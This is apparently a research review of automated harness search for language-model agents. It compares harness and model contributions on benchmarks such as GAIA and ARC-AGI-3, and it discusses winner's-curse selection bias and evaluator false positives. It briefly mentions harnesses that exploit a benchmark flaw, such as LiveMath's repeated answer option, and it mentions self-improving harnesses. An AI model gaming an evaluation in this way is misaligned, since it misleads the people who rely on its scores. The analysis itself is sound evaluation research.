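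Each evaluation in the search cost roughly $120 to $160, so evaluating the 22 candidates cost about $2,600 to $3,500, not counting the proposer, which ran on a subscription. That is over a hundred times the $20 budget of each search by Yang and colleagues. An earlier version of the harness raised the share of criteria met by 14.4 points on a sister model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, but by only 0.4 points on Nemotron-3 Ultra, which is from another family. Code that repaired broken tool calls helped Nemotron, but instructions written for DeepSeek hurt its performance on tasks it could already finish.

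### Extra inference instead of a larger model

Before automated harness search became common, researchers had asked the related question of whether a small model with more computation per question can replace a large one. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of Google's PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger on competition mathematics. The small model could revise its answers or search among many attempts using a trained verifier, while the large model gave one answer.

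To make the comparison fair, they set the total computation equal, including training. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating T tokens takes about 2NT. A model M times larger multiplies both. If the small model gets the same total, its computation per question can grow by a factor of

M + 3 · (D/T) · (M − 1)

With M at 14, this factor depends mainly on how heavily people use the model. If it generates 0.16 tokens for every token of training data, the small model can use about 258 times its normal computation per question. At 0.79 tokens the factor is about 63, and at 22 tokens it is 16. Heavy use favours the large model because its extra training is spread over more questions.

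The small model did better on easy and medium questions and when the expected use was light. On the hardest questions, extra inference hardly helped, and a larger model was the better use of compute. This is because repeated attempts help little when each one is very unlikely to succeed. If one attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a perfect checker picks out the right answer, 16 attempts succeed about 15% of the time and 258 attempts succeed 93% of the time. If one attempt succeeds once in 100,000, even 258 attempts succeed only 0.3% of the time. Training can raise the success rate of a single attempt, which repeated attempts leave unchanged. Hard HotpotQA questions showed a similar pattern two years later, with the larger model ahead in coverage.

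These models are long obsolete, and the comparison favored the small one. Snell and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from 2,048 attempts but didn't count those attempts in the compute budget. They also made the rival model larger without training it on more data, which isn't the most efficient way to use extra training compute. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) also stresses that the result depends on which resources are counted and holds only if the small model already has useful success.

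Later tests gave conflicting results. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after researchers tuned the method of extra inference to the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the question. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that several copies of Llama 3.1 8B working together scored below the 64.3% that Llama 3.1 70B reached with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, even when the small models used more computation. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, may have reduced the small model's performance more than the large one's.

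Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure the resources a model uses. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, argue that counting arithmetic alone makes small models look more efficient than they are. A model keeps a record of all earlier tokens in memory and rereads it to generate each new token. Doubling the parameters of a Qwen3 model enlarges this record by only about 18%. For 32,000 tokens, the record takes up 3.5 GB for the 0.6B model, almost three times the size of the model, and 8 GB for the 32B model. A long chain of reasoning on a small model therefore uses much more resources than the model's parameter count suggests.

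Sadhukhan and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B beat the 4B and 8B models on AIME mathematics questions when all three used the same resources, counting memory traffic as well as computation. This held even when resources were limited. Extra resources helped most when used first to move up to a model of about 14 billion parameters, and only then for longer reasoning or more attempts. In another model family the threshold was 7 billion. The study counted a question as solved if any attempt was right, so its results for repeated attempts assume a checker that can always identify a correct answer.

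A developer who trains a model from scratch can also choose its size and training data with repeated sampling in mind. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) puts training and sampling into one compute budget, 6ND + 2Nk, where N is the model size, D is the amount of training data and k is the number of samples. Optimizing all three together leads to a much smaller model than the Chinchilla rule recommends, trained on much more data. The method predicts pass@k, so this advice too applies mainly where something can identify the correct answer.

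## How much of an agent's performance comes from its harness and how much from its model?

We can better judge what harness search can achieve if we know how much scores change when someone swaps either the harness or the model and keeps the other fixed. Nearly all the evidence comes from harnesses that people built by hand. If two of these score very differently with the same model, the worse one failed to use some of the model's ability. A search might recover that ability, but it wouldn't necessarily beat the better harness.

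### Early estimates in training compute

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues converted published results into compute-equivalent gains, which are multiples of training compute. Some of the techniques they surveyed need fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small, specialised data set. Others leave the weights unchanged, and only these are changes to the harness.

| Technique | Weights changed? | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per answer, as a multiple |
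|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | No | Over 26 on SuperGLUE, lower on other benchmarks | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought (asking for step-by-step reasoning) | No | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| LATS, an agent that explores many lines of attack | No | Over 10 on HumanEval, a set of programming problems | About 80 |
| WebGPT (use of a web browser) | Yes | Over 13 on a question-answering benchmark | 1 |
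| Trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Yes | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 |
| InstructGPT (training on human instructions and preferences) | Yes | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 1 |

The survey's largest figures, in the thousands, all involve fine-tuning. The harness techniques also make each answer much more expensive. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with ten times the compute is about 3.2 times as large, so each answer costs about 3.2 times as much, whereas LATS makes each answer cost 80 times as much. LATS therefore made sense only for light use or for a developer who couldn't afford the training run.

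These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. Techniques have also moved from the harness into the model. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of unfamiliar games, points out that chain of thought began as a harness around GPT-3. It predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will end up behind the model's API. A gain that the 2023 survey credits to the prompt would then be credited to the model.

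### Two analyses with opposite results

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in a 2026 analysis separate from the study of algorithmic progress, used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of AI agents. The data cover 18 models and eight benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and scientific work. On most benchmarks, the models ran both in a general-purpose harness and in one designed for that benchmark.

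In the strongest cases, switching to the specialised harness cut the cost of the same accuracy about a hundredfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving equals roughly two years of progress. The effect varied widely. The specialised harness made models both cheaper and more accurate on ScienceAgentBench, but it helped some models and hurt others on GAIA, a benchmark of questions for a general assistant.

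They then asked whether the model or the harness explained more of the variation in accuracy. They converted accuracy p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Price and benchmark together explained about 52% of the variance. Adding a term for each harness improved the prediction more than adding a term for each model.

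By contrast, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports that the choice of model explained more of the variation than the choice of harness in Exgentic, an IBM study. It says that Bandel and colleagues compared five harnesses and five models on six benchmarks. A blog post, *The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), says the model explained 28.2% of the variation and the harness 0.6%. These figures are second-hand and unchecked. The summaries also conflict, since the blog post says the harnesses didn't differ significantly once the model was taken into account, whereas Rodionov reports that the harness still mattered within a given model.

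### How both results can be true

The share of variance attributed to the model or the harness depends on which ones the researchers chose. Exgentic compared five general-purpose harnesses, including Claude Code, without customising any of them for the tasks. If all five are competent and similar, the choice between them can't explain much of the variance. The leaderboard compares a general harness with specialised ones, so its harnesses differ more. Gundlach and colleagues caution that their results depend heavily on the general harness they used as a baseline, and that the specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

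Controlling for price also makes the model look less important. Better models tend to cost more, so the leaderboard analysis counts part of their advantage as an effect of price. The analysis also favours the harness because most harnesses appear on only one benchmark. The term for a harness can therefore fit that benchmark closely, while the term for a model has to fit its results on all the benchmarks at once.

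A harness can also make no difference on average but matter a great deal for a particular model. Suppose model A scores 80% in the first harness and 60% in the second, while model B scores 40% and 60%. Both harnesses average 60%, so the harness alone explains none of the variance, yet each model scores 20 points higher in its better harness. This could reconcile the two accounts of Exgentic.

Shares of variance also exaggerate differences, because variance grows with the square of the gap between scores. The model's 28.2% share is 47 times the harness's 0.6%, but scores typically differ only about seven times as much between models as between harnesses.

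A developer with a fixed model mainly needs to know how much a better harness would raise that model's score, which requires running the model in both harnesses on the same tasks. The percentages of performance attributed to the harness and to the model are of little use to that developer.

### Three harnesses on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, made such a comparison and registered the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. It covered five models, 139 GAIA questions and three attempts per question. The three harnesses organise the work differently:

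- ReAct alternates between taking an action and looking at the result.
- Planner-Actor-Rater gives planning, acting and reviewing to separate roles, all played by the same model.
- Planner-then-executor makes the model write a full plan before it can use any tools.

The table shows the accuracy of the three leading models on the harder questions, in ReAct and in whichever harness suited each model best.

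| Model | ReAct | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 82% |

With the ReAct harness, GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by 20 points. When each model uses its best harness, all three models are within four points of each other. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the smaller gap, because ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per question across the five models, while the other two harnesses averaged about nine and six.

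However, the 28-point gain for Opus 4.7 is probably too high. It excludes runs that failed because of a software fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, and those runs may have involved harder questions than the rest. If they count as wrong answers, the gain is 14 points, which is probably too low.

The harnesses also differed in their tools. ReAct had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two harnesses shared the same tools, and the statistical model estimated nearly the same advantage over ReAct for Opus 4.7 in both (1.20 and 1.29 in log-odds). Much of the gap may therefore come from the tools rather than how the harness organises the work. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off, so the gaps might differ in normal use.

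Starace had predicted that the harness would matter less for stronger models. This was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest Claude model depended on its harness as much as the weakest. These figures also exclude the runs affected by the software fault.

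### Commercial harnesses against simple ones

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether commercial coding agents perform far better than a simple loop. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. It normally uses ReAct or Triframe, which generates several possible actions and has copies of the model rate them.

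METR compared the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and that of GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe. It resampled the data many times to see how much chance could affect the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the time horizon.

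One reason may be that companies design these products for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, though there was no user. METR also acknowledges that its versions of the two products were imperfect and that the specialised GPT-5-Codex model might have done better in Codex.

On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, by contrast, Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. That comparison involved different alternative harnesses and a different kind of task. A commercial harness can therefore greatly outperform one alternative without improving on another.

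It is also hard to predict from a model's developer which harness will suit it. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. On the harder GAIA questions, Planner-Actor-Rater, which Starace based loosely on Triframe, helped the Claude models and made little difference to GPT-5.5. A rule such as "Claude works best in a simple loop" would have failed on those questions.

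### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score on its official leaderboard was about 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness, the Provider Adapter. Both scores come from games that ARC Prize does not release to the public.

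The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI built for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
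| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

Astra scored higher and cost less in the adapter than in the standard harness at every level of effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the standard harness. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter.

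OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the cause in July, using the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When the harness kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

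OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI also trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, which the standard harness removes. Much of the adapter's gain is better described as removing a handicap than as adding a new ability.

### Dividing the gain between model and harness

Press coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but according to TNW, Sol's score came from the standard harness. In that harness, the new model raised the score by 54.9 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. At maximum effort, the adapter then raised it another 35.9 points, to 98.6%, so by this count the model contributed more than the adapter.

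On the log-odds scale that Gundlach and colleagues used, the order reverses, with the new model adding 3.0 units and the adapter 3.7, because the adapter removed almost all of the remaining shortfall. Neither scale is clearly right here, since an ARC-AGI-3 score combines levels completed with the number of actions used. The split between model and harness also depends on which is changed first.

Even the like-for-like rise from 0.5% to 62.7% reflects everything that several companies improved in under six months, so it does not isolate the effect of more training compute. A new model also brings changes in data, algorithms and training methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so it is not known how much extra compute alone would produce the same rise.

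Some of that improvement may come from the model making for itself what a harness would otherwise supply. In the standard harness, Astra invented a compact notation to record the positions of objects, the rules of the game and its plans. When a different harness let it run code, it wrote maze solvers, planners and other tools for particular games.

### A ladder of harnesses for GPT-5.6 Sol

Rodionov's and OpenAI's experiments together give a wider range of scores for one fixed model. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the same 25 public games.

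| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's version, which keeps reasoning and summarises the history | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's general agent, built on Codex | 89.6% |
| Rodionov's agent designed for ARC-AGI-3 | 97.9% |

The two teams' tests differed in details such as the limit on actions, so small differences between their scores mean little. But the rise from 38.3% to 89.6% is far too large to dismiss for that reason. Rodionov's general agent could write and run programs, keep files, and view the game as both images and text. A harness designed for these games added only another 8 points.

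A search that starts from a bare harness could therefore raise the score enormously by adding memory and a programming workspace, though developers already know to include both. A search that starts from a good general agent has far fewer improvements left to find.

Rodionov also ran these agents with GPT-5.5, which allows a direct comparison between the effects of changing the harness and changing the model. Token use is given as a weighted count, in millions.

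| Model and effort | General agent: score (cost) | Specialised agent: score (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% (9.4) | 53.2% (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% (16.1) | 71.1% (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% (16.3) | 92.2% (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% (15.3) | 97.9% (26.3) |

At extra-high effort, switching GPT-5.5 to the specialised agent raised the score by 20.6 points. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Sol in the general agent raised it by almost as much, 20.4 points, but the specialised agent needed four times as many weighted tokens.

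The harness seems to matter less for Sol at maximum effort, where the specialised agent adds only 8 points, partly because Sol's score has little room to rise. It still removes 79% of Sol's remaining shortfall, compared with 35% of GPT-5.5's at high effort.

The specialised agent sorts the records by level and attempt, makes the model keep a written description of how the game works, and restarts a lost game automatically. It contains no extra rules or solutions. The general agent had the same information and could have organised it the same way, but evidently didn't organise it well enough. When Rodionov gave the general agent only the automatic restart and an instruction to stop and report problems, it closed much of the gap.

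The instruction to stop and report is the kind of small edit that a search could also find. The general agent originally had to continue until it finished, but in the new version it should stop when it is unsure and report the problem. Nobody reads the report, and a script just reminds the agent of its goal and tells it to go on. The change raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.4 to 7.3 points across the four settings. It also helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes that Rodionov had not used to choose the instruction. On Terminal-Bench, it had small effects in both directions. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 and the mazes came with higher token use, and Rodionov didn't compare the two versions at equal cost.

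More experience didn't always help either. Before some mazes, the agents solved seven tutorials with open maps. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores on the target mazes at both effort levels and raised Sol's at extra-high effort. A search that tested the tutorials only on GPT-5.5 would have rejected them and missed the gain for Sol.

### Fitting the model to the harness

If a model and its harness depend on each other this closely, improving them together may work better than improving either alone. *HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. In each of three rounds, GPT-5.5 diagnoses failures and edits the harness. The system then uses successful runs in the new harness to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Because the model changes too, the gain does not come from the harness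 alone.

On API-Bank, a test of tool use, the original pair of model and harness solved 69.3% of the tasks and the final pair solved 77.2%. The final harness with earlier versions of the model averaged 71.9%, and the final model with earlier harnesses averaged 71.1%. Adding those two gains to the starting score gives 73.7%, so nearly half of the total improvement seems to come from how well the final model and harness work together. However, the percentages are consistent with a test of 114 tasks, in which case this effect would account for only about four of them.

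Chen and colleagues also tested each half of the process separately on ToolHop, another test of tool use. Editing only the harness raised accuracy by 9.2 points, training only the model raised it by 5.6, and doing both raised it by 11.8. The combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, 14.8 points, so the two methods probably fixed some of the same failures.

The harness contributed more than training in this experiment, but the earlier harness searches that Chen and colleagues tested suggest the opposite. With Qwen3-4B on ToolHop, the best of those five searches reached 44.6%, while reinforcement learning in a fixed harness reached 49.7%. Which matters more therefore depends partly on how good the search is. Chen and colleagues did not test larger models, and matching the harness to the model might help less with a frontier model that already works well in many harnesses.

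Companies that own both the model and the harness can match them to each other on a much larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other, though their data can't show whether Anthropic does this. An outside developer searching for a harness to suit a finished model can adapt only the harness.

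## Where does search stop paying, and why?

Searches over learners and over harnesses both tend to make their largest gains early. The remedy for the later slowdown depends on whether the developer has run out of good candidates or can't distinguish good candidates from lucky ones with the existing tests.

### Drawing more candidates

The simplest search draws candidates independently and keeps the best. If their true scores follow a normal distribution and the search measures them perfectly, the best of 10 scores on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 scores 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 scores 3.2 above. The first 10 candidates therefore raise the best score almost as much as the next 990 do.

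The standard deviation of accuracy varies between search spaces. In the 2019 test of the DARTS space, the best of 214 random networks was 0.53 percentage points more accurate than the average one, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.19 points. Training ten times as many networks would raise the best network's expected accuracy by only about 0.13 points, no more than the effect of changing the random seed.

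Training compute has diminishing returns too, but each tenfold increase lowers loss far more than search does. At the Chinchilla exponent, ten times the compute would lower the tuned AdamW model's loss by about 0.46, and the next tenfold increase would remove the same share of what is left. If a developer instead used that compute for ten runs of the original size, with settings whose losses had a standard deviation of 0.02, the best run's loss would be about 0.03 below the average. The best of 1,000 such runs would be only 0.065 below it.

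A guided search can gain more than this calculation predicts, because it builds new candidates from the best one so far, so each round draws from a better distribution. If each round of ten candidates raised the average to the previous winner's score and kept the same spread, ten rounds would gain 15 standard deviations, instead of the 2.5 gained by drawing all 100 candidates from the original distribution.

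Real searches fall well short of this because most changes to a good candidate make it worse. If an edit changes the score by μ on average, with a standard deviation of s, the best of K edits changes it by

μ + κ·s

where κ is the expected best of K draws in standard deviations (1.03 for four draws). When the average harm is much larger than the spread, most rounds produce nothing worth keeping. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, with four rewrites per round. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

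Guidance still helps on problems where gradual refinement works well. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) compared refinement with independent sampling on three geometry problems, using the same number of model calls for both. A score of 1 matches the best published solution. With 128 calls to Qwen3-8B, refinement scored 0.12 higher on packing circles and 0.10 higher on spacing points evenly. The advantage on spacing points shrank to 0.02 as scores approached the maximum. These advantages are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers tried several ways of dividing the calls into rounds and reported the best.

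### The best candidate in the search space

A search can do no better than the best candidate in its search space. In the architecture-search experiments of Wen and colleagues, regularised evolution came close to this limit. After training 5,000 networks from NAS-Bench-101, it had found one with an average validation accuracy of 95.06%. The highest average in the whole space was 95.13%, so more searching could have added at most 0.07 percentage points.

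Widening the search space can raise the limit, as when experts restated a mathematical problem and every search method then beat the old record. But a proposer may leave most of the wider space unexplored. Park and colleagues found that 83% of the edits that added a new tool improved the score on the batch of tasks that prompted them, as did 71% of the edits to the agent's main loop. Without guidance, only 4% of the proposer's edits added a tool or changed the main loop or the agent's configuration, compared with over 25% when it had a list of edit types and a schedule for trying them. Removing the list and schedule lowered the final test score on GAIA2 from 62.0% to 56.9%.

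For harnesses written as program code, it is hard to say what the best possible one would be. The search space even includes programs that solve the task without the model, like the one that played the household games. In practice, the search is often limited by what the proposer can write.

### Choosing the luckiest candidate

Search scores are noisy, so picking the highest one favours lucky candidates. Suppose 20 candidates have true scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points.

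1. The measured scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points.
2. The best of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to be 6.7 points better than the average candidate.
3. True differences account for only 2² / (2² + 3²), or 31%, of the variance in the measured scores. The winner is therefore really about 2.1 points better than average.

With perfect measurement, the search would have found a candidate 3.7 points better than average. So the noise exaggerates the gain and leads the search to pick a worse candidate.

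With four times the budget, a developer could test 80 candidates instead of 20, raising the winner's true advantage from 2.1 to 2.7 points. Testing the original 20 on four times as many tasks would instead halve the error and raise the advantage to 3.0 points. Even an error of 3 points is optimistic for many harness searches. A system that solves about half of its tasks needs roughly 280 independent pass-or-fail tasks to get the error that low, although running every candidate on the same tasks makes comparisons more precise.

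Hu and Tang measured the effect by scoring the results of their searches on 600 questions not used for selection. They fixed their hypotheses and main analyses before running the experiment. When the search used 16 questions to choose between versions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the held-out ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, with 16 questions, the score on the selection questions rose 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell 0.6 points.

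More questions also led to better choices on TREC, a test of classifying questions by topic. The real gain for a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the search gained at most 3.1 points, regardless of the number of questions.

Hu and Tang tested rules that required stronger evidence before accepting a change, but none reliably beat simply keeping whatever scored higher. A standard significance test reduced the real improvement on TREC by 7 to 12 points, because it also rejected good changes.

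Measuring the final gain without bias is easier. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the exaggeration on average, though individual estimates were still typically off by about 6 points.

### Mistakes in the evaluator

Running more tests averages out an evaluator's random errors, but a mistake it makes every time will keep misleading the search. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), early evidence came from Bradley Brown and colleagues, who studied repeated sampling in 2024. They found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, grows roughly as a power law in the number of attempts across mathematics, programming and formal proofs. However, majority voting and learned scoring models stopped improving well below coverage, because they often failed to pick out a correct answer that was among the attempts. Stroebl and colleagues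 showed in the same year that wrong programs that pass a test suite limit the accuracy of resampling, and that the best number of attempts is often small.

*Mining or Synthesis?* offers a formula that helps to explain the limit. If a model's answer is right with probability α, and the checker accepts every right answer and a fraction ε of the wrong ones, then *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong as

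(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

Suppose the checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right 5% of the time, 49% are wrong, and if it is right 1% of the time, 83% are wrong. These percentages don't depend on the number of attempts, so a developer who keeps sampling until an answer passes can raise the accuracy of a model that is right 5% of the time to 51% at most.

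When tasks vary in difficulty, the model solves the easy ones within a few attempts. After that, most newly accepted answers are for the hardest tasks, and most of those answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does harm, continuing to sample can eventually be worse than stopping.

Later work found the same problem in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual checking and found that the gap between the two persisted as the number of samples grew. False positives were also more common on harder benchmarks.

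A mistake can spread in a guided search. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of AI-driven discovery, describes how wrongly accepted results shape later proposals, which then reproduce the error. For example, a harness that exploits a benchmark flaw, like the repeated answer option in LiveMath, can become the parent of later candidates.

### Steps the model cannot do

Even with a perfect evaluator, a harness often has to leave part of the work to the model. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the model succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them but only 5% of the time on the tenth, so it completes the whole task 4.6% of the time. A harness that makes the other nine steps perfect raises this to only 5%. To do better, the harness would have to replace the difficult step with code, supply information that makes it easier, or find a route that avoids it.

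The office-work experiments suggest that small models can't use some useful designs. Yang and colleagues allowed the search to create sub-agents, which can split a long task into shorter ones, but none of the successful harnesses used them. The researchers suspect that small models struggle to track and coordinate sub-agents, though they acknowledge that the proposer may have designed the sub-agents badly. They attribute the difficulty of the stock-alert task, on which Ministral never succeeded, to the need to track long histories.

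Xing and colleagues measured this more directly in their geometry experiments by fitting a curve to the shortfall from the best published circle packing. With one new candidate per round, ten times as many rounds removed about 75% of the shortfall for Qwen3-8B but only 16% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The curve summarizes only their own runs and may not hold for other tasks.

Parameter count doesn't reliably predict which models can benefit from search. On the Heilbronn triangle problem, two of the search systems never got a valid solution from Llama-3.1-8B in 512 calls. The best method averaged 0.44 with Llama and 0.87 with Qwen3-8B, a newer model of about the same size.

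### Where published curves flatten

A score may stop rising for reasons that reveal little about the model, such as a benchmark with few failures left or a search that ran out of budget. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, ran the same harness search for ten rounds on two benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model started above 90%, so it had little left to gain. On FinanceAgent, which involves analysing financial documents in several steps, the score was still rising in the eighth round.

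| Search | Score or gain | Probable reason it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Regularised evolution on NAS-Bench-101 | 95.06% after 5,000 networks | Close to the best in the space (95.13%) |
| MemoHarness on LiveCodeBench | 91.2% to 95.0% throughout ten rounds | Benchmark nearly full |
| MemoHarness on FinanceAgent | 42.5% at first, 65.0% around rounds 8 and 9 | Search ended at round 10 |
| GEPA on TREC | Real gain of about 19 points after 1,000 evaluations and about the same after 2,250 | Plateau for this method |
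| GEPA on GAIA2 | 64.6% with about 2,800 task runs | Plateau for this method |
| Meta-Harness on GAIA2 | 61.5% with about 2,800 task runs | Plateau for this method |
| AutoSaddler on Terminal-Bench | 45.0% at round 2, 50.0% at round 34 | Unclear, since the test has only 40 tasks |

The GAIA2 results show that a search method can plateau below what the model can reach. AutoSaddler used the same model and starting harness as the other two methods, had passed both after 391 task runs, and peaked at 72.3%. Its lead over GEPA on the validation set is only five of 65 tasks, but it also led by 7.4 points on the separate test tasks.

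A single run can also get stuck. When Xing and colleagues repeated one search ten times with Qwen3-8B, several runs on the Heilbronn problem stalled at low scores while others kept improving. One long run of 512 calls averaged 0.68. Dividing the same number of calls among ten runs, with more going to the promising ones, raised the average to 0.87, but the improvement is uncertain because that figure has a standard error of 0.17. Still, Yang and colleagues similarly concluded that several independent searches work better than one long search at the same price. They set the budget at $20 per search because their pilot searches had stopped improving by that point.

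GEPA's plateau on TREC is more convincing because Hu and Tang tracked accuracy on held-out questions. With 16 validation questions, GEPA had a pool of 91 programs after 2,250 evaluations, but its gain on held-out questions was 18.5 points, no better than after 1,000 evaluations. The plateau didn't show in the validation score, which overstated the gain by 26.5 points. With 256 validation questions, GEPA had only nine programs in its pool and gained 19.0 points, so neither more candidates nor better measurement helped much.

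A search may also run out of failures on its own test, leaving little to guide it, long before it solves the real task. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), language models build AI agents and try to improve them over several rounds. The builds saturated early, which the study defines as scoring at least 0.99 on their internal test. Turning the optimisation on or off made no significant difference to the final results, though with only three builds per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

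### Conditions that leave room for improvement

Search helps most when the starting harness is weak. When Qwen3.5-4B rewrote its own one-sentence instruction, Hu and Tang found that the first round delivered at least 90% of the final gain. They then restarted the search from a competent instruction that an earlier run had produced. In the four runs originally planned, which used 16 selection questions, accuracy appeared to rise by 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 selection questions, held-out accuracy rose by 4.3 and 1.8 points. A good starting point thus leaves smaller improvements, which take more precise measurements to find.

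Detailed feedback helps a search find the improvements that remain. Park and colleagues tested a version of AutoSaddler that explained each failure with a single model call, rather than letting the proposer investigate the full record and the harness code. After 25 rounds, this version had found five edits that improved the score on their batch of tasks, while the full system had found 13. Its final score on the GAIA2 test tasks was 57.8%, compared with 62.0% for the full system. Yang and colleagues at first converted the records of failed runs into a more readable format, but this sometimes removed useful details, and the raw records worked better. They also tried a cheaper proposer, which allowed more rounds for the same money but led to worse harnesses.

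The third condition is new information from the environment. This probably also explains why Kim and colleagues found larger gains in coverage on multi-step questions than on text classification. The steady rise on FinanceAgent fits this explanation, because the agent consults documents and tools as it works. The comparison with LiveCodeBench is weaker evidence, since FinanceAgent also started with far more failures to fix.

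## Can a harness alone make a fixed model far more capable?

The claim that better software could make an existing model far more capable can mean at least four things:

1. A harness can make a model succeed more often at tasks it already solves some of the time. Kim and colleagues showed this for predicting criminal charges.
2. A harness can let a small model replace a larger one on a defined family of tasks. Yang and colleagues make this claim for routine office work.
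3. A harness can improve a model on all kinds of tasks by as much as orders of magnitude more training compute would. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) comes close to this view with its idea of "unhobbling".
4. A harness can keep improving itself while the model's weights stay frozen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe self-accelerating improvement as their long-term motivation.

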